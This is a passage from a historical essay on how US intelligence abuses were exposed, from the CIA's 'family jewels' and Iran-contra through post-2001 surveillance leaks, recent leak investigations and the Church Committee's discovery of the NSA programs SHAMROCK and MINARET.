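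Some CIA employees thought this work was outside the agency's charter. Helms called a few of the younger ones into a conference room and told them that the president had asked for it. He described the meeting in 1988, when the CIA interviewed him and William Colby separately about this period. The agency's journal later published extracts, edited by Nicholas Dujmovic, as *Oral History*. In it, the two former directors agree that the domestic abuses were minor but disagree about how Colby dealt with the press and Congress.

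The CIA's next director, James Schlesinger, exposed the matter within the agency, for reasons that had little to do with CHAOS. In the spring of 1973 he kept learning of connections between the CIA and the Watergate burglars that his staff had not told him about. On 9 May he ordered all employees to report anything, past or present, that might fall outside the agency's legal charter. Colby, who drafted the order, later said the intention was to "find this stuff out and keep it to ourselves", and then correct it.

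The CIA's inspector general, who at the time reported only to the director, compiled the replies into a 693-page file that people in the agency called the "family jewels". It covered CHAOS, twenty years of opening mail to and from the Soviet Union, break-ins, wiretaps on reporters, drug experiments on people who did not know they were subjects, and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. The file was unusually thorough for an internal review. Colby, who was about to succeed Schlesinger, wrote instructions on each item, ending some activities and restricting others.

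Colby and Schlesinger also agreed that the congressional committees should know about the material. Apparently neither thought to tell the White House, which still puzzled Colby fifteen years later. Edward Hébert, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, listened politely for a while and sent Colby to Lucien Nedzi, who ran its CIA subcommittee. Nedzi went through the material in detail and asked why the agency didn't release it "and get the catharsis out of the way". Colby talked him out of it, saying that the press would sensationalize it. Nedzi asked for an assurance that nothing like that would happen again, and Colby gave it. In the Senate, John Stennis had Colby brief Stuart Symington, who did not seem eager to hear about it and ended the conversation with "OK, thanks."

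Snider adds that Nedzi was the only one of the four who asked to see the file, and that he did not pursue the matter. They all agreed to leave the subject out of Colby's confirmation hearings, on the grounds that the activities were over and Colby had played no part in them.

They were not quite over, by Colby's own chronology. He told the managers of CHAOS in August 1973 to concentrate on foreigners, but he did not close the program until March 1974. He may have meant only that the improper parts had ended, since he considered the program itself lawful. Even so, a legislator who had asked for an update that autumn would have learned that the CIA was still running it, but nothing in Colby's account or Snider's suggests that anyone asked.

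The overseers knew roughly a year and a half before the public did, and they did nothing. The agency had volunteered the information, so the committees had only to react. Nedzi at least had the excuse that nobody had worked out what a congressman in his position should do. He told an interviewer in 1973 that he found it "a bit unsettling" that the scope of real oversight was still so uncertain after 26 years. He may also have been too friendly with the agency. An internal CIA paper called him "an invaluable ally" in handling problems in the House.

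In 1974 Congressman Michael Harrington used a House rule to read the transcript of Colby's secret testimony to Nedzi's subcommittee about CIA operations in Chile. Newspapers soon reported the substance of the testimony, and Snider has no doubt that Harrington leaked it. The outcry led to the Hughes-Ryan Amendment on covert action.

In June 1975, the *New York Times* reported that Nedzi had known about the family jewels. He was by then chairman of the House's new committee to investigate the CIA, and because he had kept silent, his fellow Democrats would no longer work under him. The House refused his resignation by 290 votes to 64, but he stepped aside anyway. Snider writes in another passage that the oversight subcommittees "had known nothing of these activities". The subcommittees as bodies did not know, but only because the leaders whom Colby had told kept the matter to themselves.

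### How Hersh got the story

Seymour Hersh's story appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* on 22 December 1974. It described a huge CIA operation against the antiwar movement and other dissidents, with files on as many as 10,000 Americans, as well as break-ins, wiretaps and mail opening going back to the 1950s. The operation against dissidents, known as CHAOS, had begun a little over seven years before the story ran, and the mail opening more than twenty years before, but both programs had already ended.

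Colby said in 1988 that Hersh could not have written his story without the review of 1973. The story's wording supports him. *The CIA's Family Jewels* (Blanton, 2007) quotes it as saying that a check of the agency's domestic files, "ordered last year", had produced evidence of dozens of other illegal activities. Schlesinger's order had gone to every employee, and many had written down what they knew. The review was meant to keep the matter inside the agency, but it made the secrets much easier for a reporter to discover, because it gathered them from across a compartmented agency into one file and left many people knowing that there was something to find.

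Eight days after the story appeared, Colby told the staff how he thought Hersh had got it, in a talk preserved in the CIA's *DCI Briefing Concerning Domestic Activities* (1975). He thought Hersh had heard about CHAOS from former employees and had picked up hints of the rest from people who had contributed to the file, not from anyone who had read it. After that, he said, a reporter only has to take the allegation to people who are horrified by it, and they will correct him with the real facts.

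This is a fair description of what Colby had just done himself. He had agreed to see Hersh that December because he hoped to tone the story down, and partly because he felt he owed him a favor. About a year earlier, at Colby's request, Hersh had dropped a story about a secret CIA ship built to raise a Soviet submarine. At the meeting Colby said that there had been no massive operation, only a few things over 25 years that were "a little bit over the line". Hersh took this as confirmation. Helms said that Colby was "obviously" the source, but Helms was ambassador to Iran at the time, and he thought Colby had been badly wrong to give Congress so many secret papers. Colby did confirm the story, but Hersh already had most of it before they met.

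Colby maintained for the rest of his life that Hersh's story was exaggerated, arguing that it had combined unrelated activities. CHAOS was a counterintelligence program with a foreign purpose. The break-ins and wiretaps were mostly attempts by the agency's security office to trace leaks. The mail opening was a way of finding leads in the Soviet Union and had started long before the Vietnam protests. His argument has some merit. Hersh's "dozens" of illegal activities also looks high compared with the list of 18 that Colby gave the Justice Department on 31 December, although several items on that list cover more than one incident.

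Hersh did well on the facts that could be checked. His figure of 10,000 files was off by 56. Colby wrote to President Ford to rebut the story, but in the letter he admitted to three unauthorized entries, taps on two reporters and physical surveillance of five. Hersh understated the abuses in one respect, because he missed some of the worst material in the file, including the assassination plots. Colby's reassurances from those weeks call for some caution. He told the staff on 30 December that he had not asked James Angleton, the counterintelligence chief, to retire, but in 1988 he remembered telling him, "Jim, go. You are finished."

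Colby also doubted that the story was as decisive as people say. Two senators were already trying to set up a select committee on intelligence in the fall of 1974, and he thought some congressional action was bound to come after Vietnam and Watergate. This time Helms gave the reporter more credit than Colby did, saying that Congress would not have focused on the CIA without him. The timing supports Helms's view. Ford appointed a commission within two weeks of the story, and the Senate voted for an investigation just over five weeks after it ran. Colby's letter also shows that he and the acting attorney general agreed only on 21 December, the day before the story ran, to go through the activities and decide which ones needed a legal review.

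Most of Hersh's sources have never been identified, so it is hard to say what they risked. Colby said that he gave up trying to work out who they were, and he did not think of them as disloyal. Many may not have realized how much they were giving away. Retired officers had less to lose than serving ones, who could have lost their clearances and so their careers. Colby was the official whose career visibly suffered. He irritated the White House by cooperating with the investigations that followed, and within a year Ford had chosen George H. W. Bush to replace him.

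### Iran-contra and the questions Congress asked

Iran-contra is a much fairer test of oversight than anything before 1976, because Congress's two intelligence committees existed by then. In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "engaged in intelligence activities" from spending money to support the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. The staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy office, had already begun raising money for the rebels from other governments and private donors. Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the staff, ran the effort, which grew to include buying and delivering weapons.

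Reporters were the first to uncover the operation. The Village Voice's *Iran-Contra* credits the Associated Press, the *Miami Herald* and CBS News with exposing its basic outlines within a year. The stories caused some outcry in Congress but changed very little, and in June 1985 the House voted to give the contras humanitarian aid.

Two congressmen did take the reports seriously. In August 1985 Michael Barnes, who chaired the House subcommittee on Latin America, and Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House intelligence committee, wrote to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, demanding an explanation. McFarlane assured Congress in writing and in person that his staff was obeying "both the spirit and the letter of the law", according to the congressional investigators' later summary, which the American Presidency Project reproduces. He said they were not soliciting money or coordinating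 military support. Hamilton met him and believed him, and the committee dropped the matter. When McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, faced similar questions in 1986, he repeated the assurances. With Poindexter's approval, North also denied to the House intelligence committee that the staff was doing either.

The committees had evidence beyond newspaper stories. Their staff visited Central America, and the committees could see that the contras were getting weapons from somewhere. According to Snider, the two committees raised the possibility of an American role several times during 1985 and 1986, and officials kept denying it. The committees already had reason for distrust after the recent dispute over the mining of Nicaragua's harbors.

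The committees therefore asked the right people the right question more than once, but they mistakenly treated the answers as evidence. Ervin was not misled by a very similar letter from the Army in 1970 because Pyle told him what it left out. Hamilton seems to have had nobody like Pyle. He could have tried to get North's files or put officials under oath, but that would have meant confronting the White House over a policy that was gaining support. By early 1986 the CIA counted 12 of the 15 senators on the intelligence committee as favoring military aid to the contras, and in June the House approved $100 million. This growing support probably made some members less eager to find out who was supplying the weapons in the meantime.

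Several CIA officers knew about North's operation and could have told the congressional committees. They briefed the committees on Central America and went with them on trips there. The officers tried to learn as little as possible about the operation, and when legislators asked direct questions, some gave answers that a court later found to be false or misleading. One compared his position to being caught in a "giant nutcracker". He was more exposed than Pyle had been, because he still worked for the agency and telling the truth would have meant defying the White House.

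On 5 October 1986 the Sandinistas shot down a cargo plane carrying ammunition to the contras. Three of the crew died, but Eugene Hasenfus, a former Marine, survived and told his captors that he believed he was working for the CIA. Unlike most sources, he had not chosen to reveal anything and was a prisoner of the government whose enemies he had been arming. But officials could not dismiss the wrecked plane, with crew members' identity cards on board, as a reporter's mistake. Two weeks later the House Judiciary Committee asked the attorney general to have an independent counsel investigate the National Security Council staff.

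On 3 November 1986, the Lebanese magazine *Al-Shiraa* reported that the United States had been selling weapons to Iran to free American hostages, and that McFarlane had been to Tehran. The sales had begun about fifteen months earlier. The intelligence committees had been asking about Nicaragua but did not know about the sales to Iran. An appeal like the one Colby had made to Hersh about the submarine would not have worked, because the magazine had no reason to protect American secrets. Its informants were probably Iranians who risked punishment in their own country. According to the Levin Center's *The Iran-Contra Affair* (2022), the administration first denied the stories about Iran and Nicaragua, then admitted in late November that they were true and connected.

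The link between the arms sales and the contras was the one part of the affair that neither reporters nor Congress found. On 22 November Justice Department officials investigating the arms sales found a memorandum showing that some of the profits had gone to buy supplies for the contras. The attorney general announced this three days later. The executive branch's inquiry into itself worked quickly, but it took place only because the arms sales were already a public scandal.

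Both houses then set up special committees, which merged their investigations. Hamilton chaired the House committee and spent much of 1987 establishing that McFarlane had misled him. The committees reviewed 300,000 documents, interviewed 500 people and published a 690-page report that November. A separate criminal investigation took years longer, and the Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* concludes that high-ranking officials broke laws and executive orders. North testified that the CIA's director, William Casey, had known about the use of the Iranian money. Casey had fallen ill the day before he was due to answer questions about it, and he died before North testified. The investigators found no document that settled whether Casey had known.

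## Leaks after 2001: secret prisons, warrantless wiretapping and bulk phone records

After 11 September 2001, the Bush administration started several secret programs that the public later learned about through leaks. By then the oversight system set up in the 1970s was about 25 years old. If abuses had stayed hidden before 1976 mainly because nobody was in a position to look for them, that system should have made later abuses easier to uncover.

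During the Iran-contra affair, officials lied to congressional committees. After 2001, officials more often told a few overseers part of the truth and forbade them to repeat it.

### The CIA's secret prisons

On 2 November 2005 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was holding al-Qaeda prisoners in secret prisons abroad known as "black sites". The story drew on current and former intelligence officials and on diplomats from three continents (Priest 2005). The prisons had operated at various times in eight countries, including Thailand, Afghanistan and several democracies in Eastern Europe. The CIA had put about 30 major suspects in sites it ran itself, where nobody outside the agency could see them, and had delivered more than 70 others to the intelligence services of Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and other countries. At one prison in Afghanistan, a young prisoner froze to death after an inexperienced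 CIA officer allegedly ordered guards to strip him and chain him to a concrete floor overnight.

The first site took prisoners in the spring of 2002, so the detection lag was about three and a half years, or less if earlier partial reports count. In December 2002 the *Post* described harsh interrogations at secret CIA facilities overseas, and in June 2003 press reports exposed the Thai prison. *Political-intelligence elites, Strategic Political Communication and the press* (Bakir, 2016) dates the exposure of the wider policy to the Abu Ghraib photographs of 2004, but credits the *Post* as the first American news outlet to publish evidence that the mistreatment was policy.

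Some overseers already knew part of this. The White House let the CIA brief only the chairmen and vice chairmen of the two intelligence committees, and only in general terms. The CIA's inspector general had finished a secret review in 2004 that criticized the interrogations. Congress had also paid for most of the prisons. Priest reports that an estimated $100 million was included in the classified annex of a spending bill for Afghanistan, so most of the members who voted for the money can't have known what it would buy.

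Priest's sources seem to have had mixed motives. Some doubted that the prisons were legal or moral, and CIA officers had been arguing for two years that the system was unsustainable and took the agency away from spying. One intelligence official called it "just a horrible burden". Officers who have argued against a program and lost are probably more willing to talk about it. Bush acknowledged the prisons in September 2006 and sent their last 14 prisoners to Guantánamo Bay. The full account, a Senate study, took eight more years.

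### Wiretapping and the story that waited a year

On 16 December 2005, six weeks after the prisons story, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau reported in the *New York Times* that the NSA was eavesdropping on people inside the United States without warrants. Bush had authorized the program in October 2001. It covered international calls and emails in which one party was thought to have links to terrorism, and it bypassed the surveillance court.

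The public learned of the warrantless wiretapping program a little over four years after it began, and could have learned of it after about three. Risen and Lichtblau had a draft before the November 2004 presidential election. Officials told the paper's editors that the program was legal and that a story would warn terrorists, and Bill Keller, the executive editor, decided not to publish. But by the end of 2005, the reporters had learned that government lawyers seriously doubted the program's legality, and Risen was about to describe the program in a book, *State of War*. Bush summoned Keller and the publisher to the Oval Office that December and again asked them to hold the story, but this time they refused.

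The *Times* told its readers that it had delayed publication for a year, but not that the delay had begun before an election, which Keller confirmed in August 2006. Katharine Graham had taken one evening to decide to print the Media files. The comparison is a little unfair, since Graham was not deciding soon after an attack that had killed almost 3,000 people, but it shows that a leak can also be held up at a newspaper, where no overseer or voter can see it.

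The administration's defense in December 2005 was that Congress had known about the wiretapping program all along. *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*, an Associated Press report by Shrader, says that some of the Democrats who had attended the briefings denied ever approving the program. The best evidence for their denial is a letter by Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, who had become the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003.

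Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, briefed Rockefeller on 17 July 2003. The CIA's director, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, and the leaders of the House committee also attended. According to Talking Points Memo, Rockefeller could not discuss the program afterwards with his staff or with other senators, even those on his own committee. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. In the main passages of the letter, reproduced by the press-monitoring group Media Matters (2006), he said that he was neither a technician nor an attorney, and that without staff or counsel he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation quotes a passage from Risen's book reporting no evidence that Cheney ever answered.

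Roberts, however, told The Washington Times (2005) that he did not recall Rockefeller objecting at the many briefings they attended together, and that Rockefeller had often expressed "vocal support" to Cheney, most recently two weeks earlier. Rockefeller's 2003 letter is better evidence about the July briefing than a memory more than two years old. He wrote in it that he was "reiterating" a concern, which suggests he had raised it at the briefing. But the letter cannot show what he said in 2005. Rockefeller may well have objected at first and then gone along.

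He had few good options. The Senate can release classified information over a president's objection, but the procedure begins with a vote of the intelligence committee, whose members he was forbidden to tell. He could have refused further briefings unless he could bring a lawyer, or spoken on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects legislators from prosecution. He did neither, and the program ran for almost two and a half more years before the story appeared. The surveillance court's presiding judge had also known about the program since early 2002, but the court's other judges had not.

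Several people with a legal duty to supervise this program already knew that it existed, and one had written that he could not do that job. The most effective objection before the leak came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of the program had no legal basis. Several officials prepared to resign, and Bush changed the program. The public learned of this internal review only later.

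One of the sources, Thomas Tamm, was a Justice Department lawyer who called the *Times* from a pay phone in a subway station. FBI agents searched his house in 2007. He identified himself the next year, and the government never charged him. Congress responded to the story mainly by passing a law in 2008 that made much of the surveillance legal, under looser supervision by the court.

### The phone records

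On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, published a secret order from the surveillance court. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The records showed which numbers were connected, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The source was Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old NSA contractor in Hawaii, who had copied a huge number of files and flown to Hong Kong to meet reporters.

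The NSA had collected such records in bulk since October 2001, at first on Bush's authority alone. In May 2006 the surveillance court began authorizing the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that everybody's records were relevant because the NSA needed a complete set to find a suspect's unknown contacts, and the court agreed. By June 2013 more than a dozen of its judges had renewed the orders more than thirty times, continuing even after they learned that the NSA had broken the court's rules.

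Both congressional intelligence committees also knew about the bulk collection of phone records. Before votes on renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department prepared a classified description of the program for all members of Congress to read. The House committee did not share the 2011 version with the rest of the House. As a result, many newly elected members voted to renew Section 215 without knowing how the NSA was using it.

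*USA Today* reported in May 2006, seven years before Snowden's leak, that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls with the help of the phone companies. Two of the companies denied taking part, the paper then conceded that it could not confirm their role, and the matter faded. The lag is therefore under five years if measured to this report and almost twelve if measured to Snowden's leak. The later date is more useful, because the 2006 report changed little and nobody could deny the court order he leaked.

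Meanwhile Ron Wyden, who had hinted in 2011 at the secret reading of the Patriot Act, was still trying to bring it to light without revealing it himself. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew this was false. His office had sent Clapper the question a day ahead and later gave him a chance to correct the record, but Wyden did not contradict him in public. *Ron Wyden Only Talks Like This*, a Forever Wars article by a reporter who worked on the *Guardian*'s story, recalls that the story finally made sense of an interview he had done years before. Most voters were unlikely to understand warnings that a specialist reporter could not decode.

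In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended it the next month. Judges and legislators had known of the program for years and thought it lawful. Better access to information would not have helped them much, because they had no one to argue the other side.

### The case against leaks

Besides the phone records, Snowden leaked files that reporters used for stories about how the NSA broke into foreign computers and listened to foreign leaders, including Germany's chancellor. Spying on foreigners abroad is the NSA's lawful job. In September 2016 the House intelligence committee said in a three-page summary of a classified report that Snowden had caused "tremendous damage to national security" and that most of his documents had nothing to do with individual privacy. Eddington replies in *When CIA and NSA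 Workers Blow the Whistle, Congress Plays Deaf* that the committee produced no evidence that the leaks had led to a single American death.

Neither argument is conclusive. The committee kept its evidence secret, and deaths are a poor measure of damage because an agency that loses a source of information can rarely tell what it would have learned. Eddington, a former CIA analyst who left after his own dispute with the agency, is no more neutral than the committee. A better reply to the critics is that Snowden gave the files to journalists, who withheld a good deal, instead of posting them all online. But the journalists had to decide what to publish without being able to see the whole program. The critics are probably right about much of the archive, but their objection hardly applies to the court order, which was only a few pages long and was enough to start the argument over phone records.

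A leak can also damage a program in which nobody has found any abuse. In June 2006 the *New York Times* revealed that the Treasury was searching international banking records for terrorist money. The paper's public editor, Byron Calame, first defended the story but decided in October that it should not have run, because the program seemed legal and nobody had shown that officials had misused it.

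The prison disclosures are harder to judge. Priest reports that after the 2003 stories Thailand insisted that the CIA close its site there, and that the two countries' work against terrorism was "lukewarm" afterwards. That was real harm, but it came from exposing a kind of prison that would have been illegal in the United States. In 2005, at the request of senior officials, the *Post* left out the names of the Eastern European countries to limit such harm.

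*The Consequences of Covering Up*, by the press-criticism group FAIR, faults the paper for withholding the locations, which it calls the most crucial information in the story. FAIR has a point. By Priest's account, the detentions were also illegal under the laws of several host countries, whose courts and voters could do nothing about prisons they could not locate. Human Rights Watch named Poland and Romania within days.

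Editors usually cannot check a claim that a story will endanger lives. John Mitchell made this claim to the *Post* in 1971, and Bush's officials made it to the *Times* in 2004. A newspaper that always defers will hold back stories about abuses, but the claim must sometimes be true, so never deferring will sooner or later do serious harm. Editors can only press officials for details and judge how convincing those details are.

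Leakers also choose what the public sees, and they may misunderstand it or have a grievance. The first stories on PRISM, another program in Snowden's files, reported that the NSA had direct access to the servers of large internet companies. The companies denied it, and the *Post* soon softened its account. Bakir describes selective authorized leaks as one way officials manage the press, which has little independent evidence to check them against. Only people with access to the files can really correct distortions from either source, so there is good reason to want a formal investigation after a leak, though this doesn't justify keeping the public ignorant until one begins.

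The most awkward objection to Snowden is that he overrode two congressional committees and a court that had approved the bulk collection of phone records. By contrast, no overseer had approved the surveillance of civilians that Christopher Pyle, an Army captain, exposed. Snowden's defenders can answer that the approval depended on a reading of the law that voters had never seen. In 2015, after two years of open argument, the House voted 338–88 to end the bulk collection, which suggests that secrecy had helped sustain the program. But Congress still let the NSA query records held by the phone companies, so it rejected the method more than the aim.

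Eddington argues that earlier complaints had already shown that official channels would not have worked for Snowden. A group of NSA employees led by the mathematician William Binney had objected when the agency dropped their surveillance system, which discarded innocent Americans' communications, for a costly alternative that never worked. They went to the House intelligence committee, which did nothing, and then to the Defense Department's inspector general, who largely agreed with them. The FBI later investigated them as suspected leakers. Snowden said their experience persuaded him that going to Congress would be pointless. The House committee maintained that the law had protected him, but Eddington points out that a pilot scheme covering contractors had lapsed by 2013.

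Binney's formal complaint was mainly about waste, so it is an imperfect guide to how a complaint about phone records would have been handled. Still, it is hard to see who could have acted on one. An inspector general who took it up would have found that the Justice Department, the committees and the court all considered the program legal.

### Disclosures of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Navy commandos had tried in 2019 to plant a listening device on the coast of North Korea. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation*, the team killed several unarmed North Koreans who came upon it. The detailed account, by Matthew Cole and Dave Philipps, relied on about two dozen confidential sources. The *Times* also reported that the Trump administration had not told the committees about the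 mission, and that congressional leaders learned of it only after an inquiry under President Biden. If so, a few overseers again knew before the public did, though years after the killings. The government has opened a leak investigation under the Espionage Act, the main law against disclosing defense secrets. This suggests that it regards at least some of the story as true, but does not confirm how the North Koreans died. Any violation of the law is still only alleged.

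The next disclosure came from an overseer and contained almost no information. On 4 February 2026 Wyden published a letter of a few lines telling the CIA's director that he had sent him a separate classified letter about "deep concerns about CIA activities", according to his office's *Wyden Expresses “Deep Concerns about CIA Activities” in Classified Letter* (2026). The Independent, in *Senator expresses ‘deep concern’ about CIA activity in cryptic letter*, could not establish whether he meant activities at home or abroad. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren* argues that every such warning from him has eventually proved right. His record is good, and the warning of 2011 was certainly justified, but he has not yet made a public allegation that can be tested here, and a warning this vague is easy to match to whatever comes out later.

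A third story, from July 2026, was about security and involved no abuse. The *Times* reported that the Secret Service had stepped in to stop President Trump from flying home from Turkey on a new presidential jet, a gift from Qatar. Trump partly confirmed the report when he said the plane would go out of service for more work. The government reacted more harshly than it had to the papers' stories in 2005.

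### What sources and reporters now risk

The Obama administration brought more cases against leakers under the Espionage Act than all earlier administrations combined. The act makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Snowden has faced charges under it since 2013 and lives in Russia.

Pressure on reporters has increased faster. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed a Biden-era policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing journalists' records or making them testify in leak cases, though she said such steps would be a last resort. On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone, watch and computers. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026), it was the first such search in a national security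 leak investigation. Natanson was not the target of the investigation, and the FBI had already arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator with a top-secret clearance. Prosecutors have charged him with keeping classified material and sharing it with a journalist.

Natanson covers the federal workforce, so her devices held messages from many people who had nothing to do with the case. Judge William Porter froze the search within a week and later ruled that the court would examine the devices itself. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026) reports that he rebuked the government's lawyers for leaving out of their warrant application a law that sharply limits searches of journalists. A second judge upheld Porter's ruling in May.

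Reporters have won most of the other fights so far. In June the Justice Department withdrew grand jury subpoenas to reporters at the *Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026, *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that "reporters are not our targets" and that his concern was officials who break their duty to keep secrets. In July prosecutors subpoenaed *Times* reporters two days after the first story on the presidential jet. NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) describes a hearing where the judge repeatedly asked how subpoenas issued so soon could be a last resort. The prosecutors also admitted mistakenly subpoenaing the phone records of one reporter's mother and two reporters' spouses. They dropped the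 subpoenas that afternoon but said the investigation would continue.

Cole's case is going worse. The government wants his testimony and two years of notes on the North Korea mission. A magistrate judge has recommended ruling against him, but the district judge has yet to rule. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press filed a brief supporting him on 17 November, which it describes in *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026).

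Private lawsuits are a separate danger. In 2017 Catherine Herridge, then at Fox News, reported on an FBI investigation of Yanping Chen, a scientist whom the government never charged. Chen is suing the government over the leak behind that reporting and wants Herridge to name her sources. A judge fined Herridge $800 a day for refusing, then suspended the fines while she asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. Stern (2026), who works for a press-freedom group, argues in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that no individual's damages are worth such harm to investigative reporting. Chen's complaint is not frivolous, though, because the leak about her exposed no government abuse and she may have no other way to learn who was responsible.

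The official routes have also become less inviting. In October 2025 most of the Pentagon press corps gave up their passes rather than accept rules under which the department could treat reporters who sought unauthorized information as security risks. The same month, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reported that lawmakers of both parties had warned that the administration's changes to inspectors general would discourage whistleblowers. The court victories of 2026 do little to protect whistleblowers, because they cover a reporter's notes and devices but not a source whom the FBI has already identified from an agency's computer logs.

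## What congressional investigations found for themselves

A large part of the Church Committee's job was to confirm and fill out what others had found about the intelligence abuses of the Cold War. Congress gets much of the credit for exposing those abuses because the committee's reports remain the main record of them. But when the committee began work in January 1975, its members had already read Seymour Hersh's stories about the CIA, and the name COINTELPRO had been public for more than a year. They had no comparable information about the NSA, so their investigation of that agency is a better test of what investigators with legal powers can discover for themselves.

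### The telegrams

The committee assigned the NSA to two young staff members, Peter Fenn and Britt Snider. Snider was a 30-year-old lawyer who had worked on Senator Ervin's inquiry into the Army, and much later he wrote a history of Congress's dealings with the CIA. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, he describes the first months as a string of failures. The Congressional Research Service sent everything on the public record about the NSA, which came to one paragraph from a government manual and a *Rolling Stone* article that was plainly wrong. The Senate's Armed Services and Appropriations committees approved the agency's budget, but each had only one staff member cleared to know about its work, and neither of those two had ever heard of a problem. Snider was told he had to understand that the NSA's people "focus on foreign targets".

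The two then tracked down NSA retirees living near Washington. The retirees were willing to talk, but the worst abuses they could describe were unfairly assigned parking spaces and a few colleagues who had cheated on their hours. Snider realized that the agency was so compartmented that he would learn nothing unless he happened to find the right person, and he didn't have an organization chart. The NSA's director, General Lew Allen, offered briefings that explained the agency's mission but gave the investigators nothing to pursue. "They must have done something," their supervisor wailed.

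The first lead came from a copy of the CIA's "family jewels" file that the Rockefeller Commission gave the committee in May 1975. Two passages concerned the NSA. One mentioned an office in New York that the CIA had provided so that the NSA could copy telegrams. The other disclosed that the CIA had asked the NSA to monitor the communications of certain Americans in the antiwar movement.

To investigate the telegrams, Snider asked the NSA about the New York office, but he heard nothing for weeks. In July he sent written questions signed by the committee's chairman, Frank Church, and the NSA replied that the matter was too sensitive for anyone but Church and the vice chairman, John Tower. Snider could not get the two senators together. Then, in early August, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had been eavesdropping on Americans' international communications. Now that the allegation was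 public, the NSA wanted to give its side, and it soon arranged a briefing.

Snider thinks the leak came from the committee, most likely from its staff, though nobody proved it. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* reports that the New York *Daily News* had published what seemed to be small parts of the story in July. So the press told the public first, but it had probably learned at least some of the story from Congress.

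The program's code name was SHAMROCK. Every day a courier took the train to New York and came back with reels of magnetic tape holding copies of the international telegrams that three companies had sent from the city the day before. The man who briefed Snider did not know how long this had gone on, how it had started or who had approved it. He suggested asking Louis Tordella, who had recently retired after many years as the NSA's deputy director.

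Tordella received Snider at home on a Sunday afternoon in September and talked into the evening. SHAMROCK was older than the NSA. During the Second World War military censors had seen all international telegrams, and in August 1945 the Army persuaded the telegraph companies to keep supplying copies. One lower-level manager ran the program from 1952 until he retired in 1970, when another took over. Tordella sometimes heard nothing about it for years. The NSA mainly wanted foreign governments' messages, but it also picked out some Americans' telegrams by name. The agency estimated that its analysts were reading about 150,000 telegrams a month in the program's last years. The committee called SHAMROCK probably the largest government interception program ever to affect Americans.

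SHAMROCK went undetected for thirty years. Snider's briefer said that the secretary of defense had ended the program in May 1975, and that this had little to do with the committee, which had received its first lead that same month. The NSA's internal history, *The Time of Investigations, Part 1 of 2*, says instead that General Allen closed it in the early 1970s because it did not pass the "smell test". The May 1975 date is more credible because the committee also gives it and was writing within a year of the event.

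Snider's inquiry is the best example of Congress uncovering an abuse that an agency had not volunteered, but some members of Congress had learned of it decades earlier. In April 1976, the Defense Department sent the committee nine documents from the National Archives while its report was at the printer. They showed that in June 1948 defense officials had told the chairmen of both Judiciary committees about the arrangement with the telegraph companies because they wanted Congress to legalize it. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in closed session, but its chairman never took it to the floor. The copying continued, and nothing suggests that either chairman told his successors.

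### A reservist, a watch list and a surprise inspection

Fenn followed the second lead, to the NSA's "watch list". From the early 1960s the agency had selected the international messages of certain Americans, at first mainly to monitor travel to Cuba and threats to the president. In 1967 it began adding people in the antiwar and civil rights movements, and in 1969 it code-named the program MINARET. According to Snider, the list included 600 Americans in 1973.

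The Justice Department learned of this abuse two years before Congress did. In 1973 Henry Petersen, who would soon lead the department's study of COINTELPRO, asked the intelligence agencies about electronic surveillance that might affect a criminal case. Their answers revealed a watch list of which, he wrote, "we had no previous knowledge". A similar question in another prosecution had revealed the wiretap on Keith Forsyth. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the list's legality was doubtful, and Allen shut it down, but neither the department nor the NSA told the public. Many of the names stayed secret much longer. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that gets government records declassified, won an appeal that revealed some, including Martin Luther King and Muhammad Ali.

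The committee also had a source, James Bamford, who later wrote the first book about the NSA. He recounts in The Intercept that in October 1974, as a law student and naval reservist, he spent two weeks on duty at Sabana Seca, an NSA listening post in Puerto Rico. An operator he had been drinking with the night before handed him earphones, and he heard Americans talking to each other. The following summer he read that the NSA claimed to have closed all its questionable operations a year and a half earlier, which he knew could not be right.

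Bamford called the committee on 1 July 1975. The staff member who answered was skeptical until Bamford mentioned Sabana Seca. Bamford later testified in secret in Church's private office. By his account, investigators then flew to Puerto Rico unannounced and found the eavesdropping still going on.

This is one man's recollection, decades later, and Snider does not mention it. But according to the committee's report, the NSA monitored some telephone links between the United States and South America until July 1975, which fits his dates well. If Bamford is right, the visit accomplished more than the NSA's briefings had because the investigators went to look for themselves instead of relying on the agency's answers, though they still needed somebody to tell them which of its many listening posts to visit.

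### What the investigators could demand

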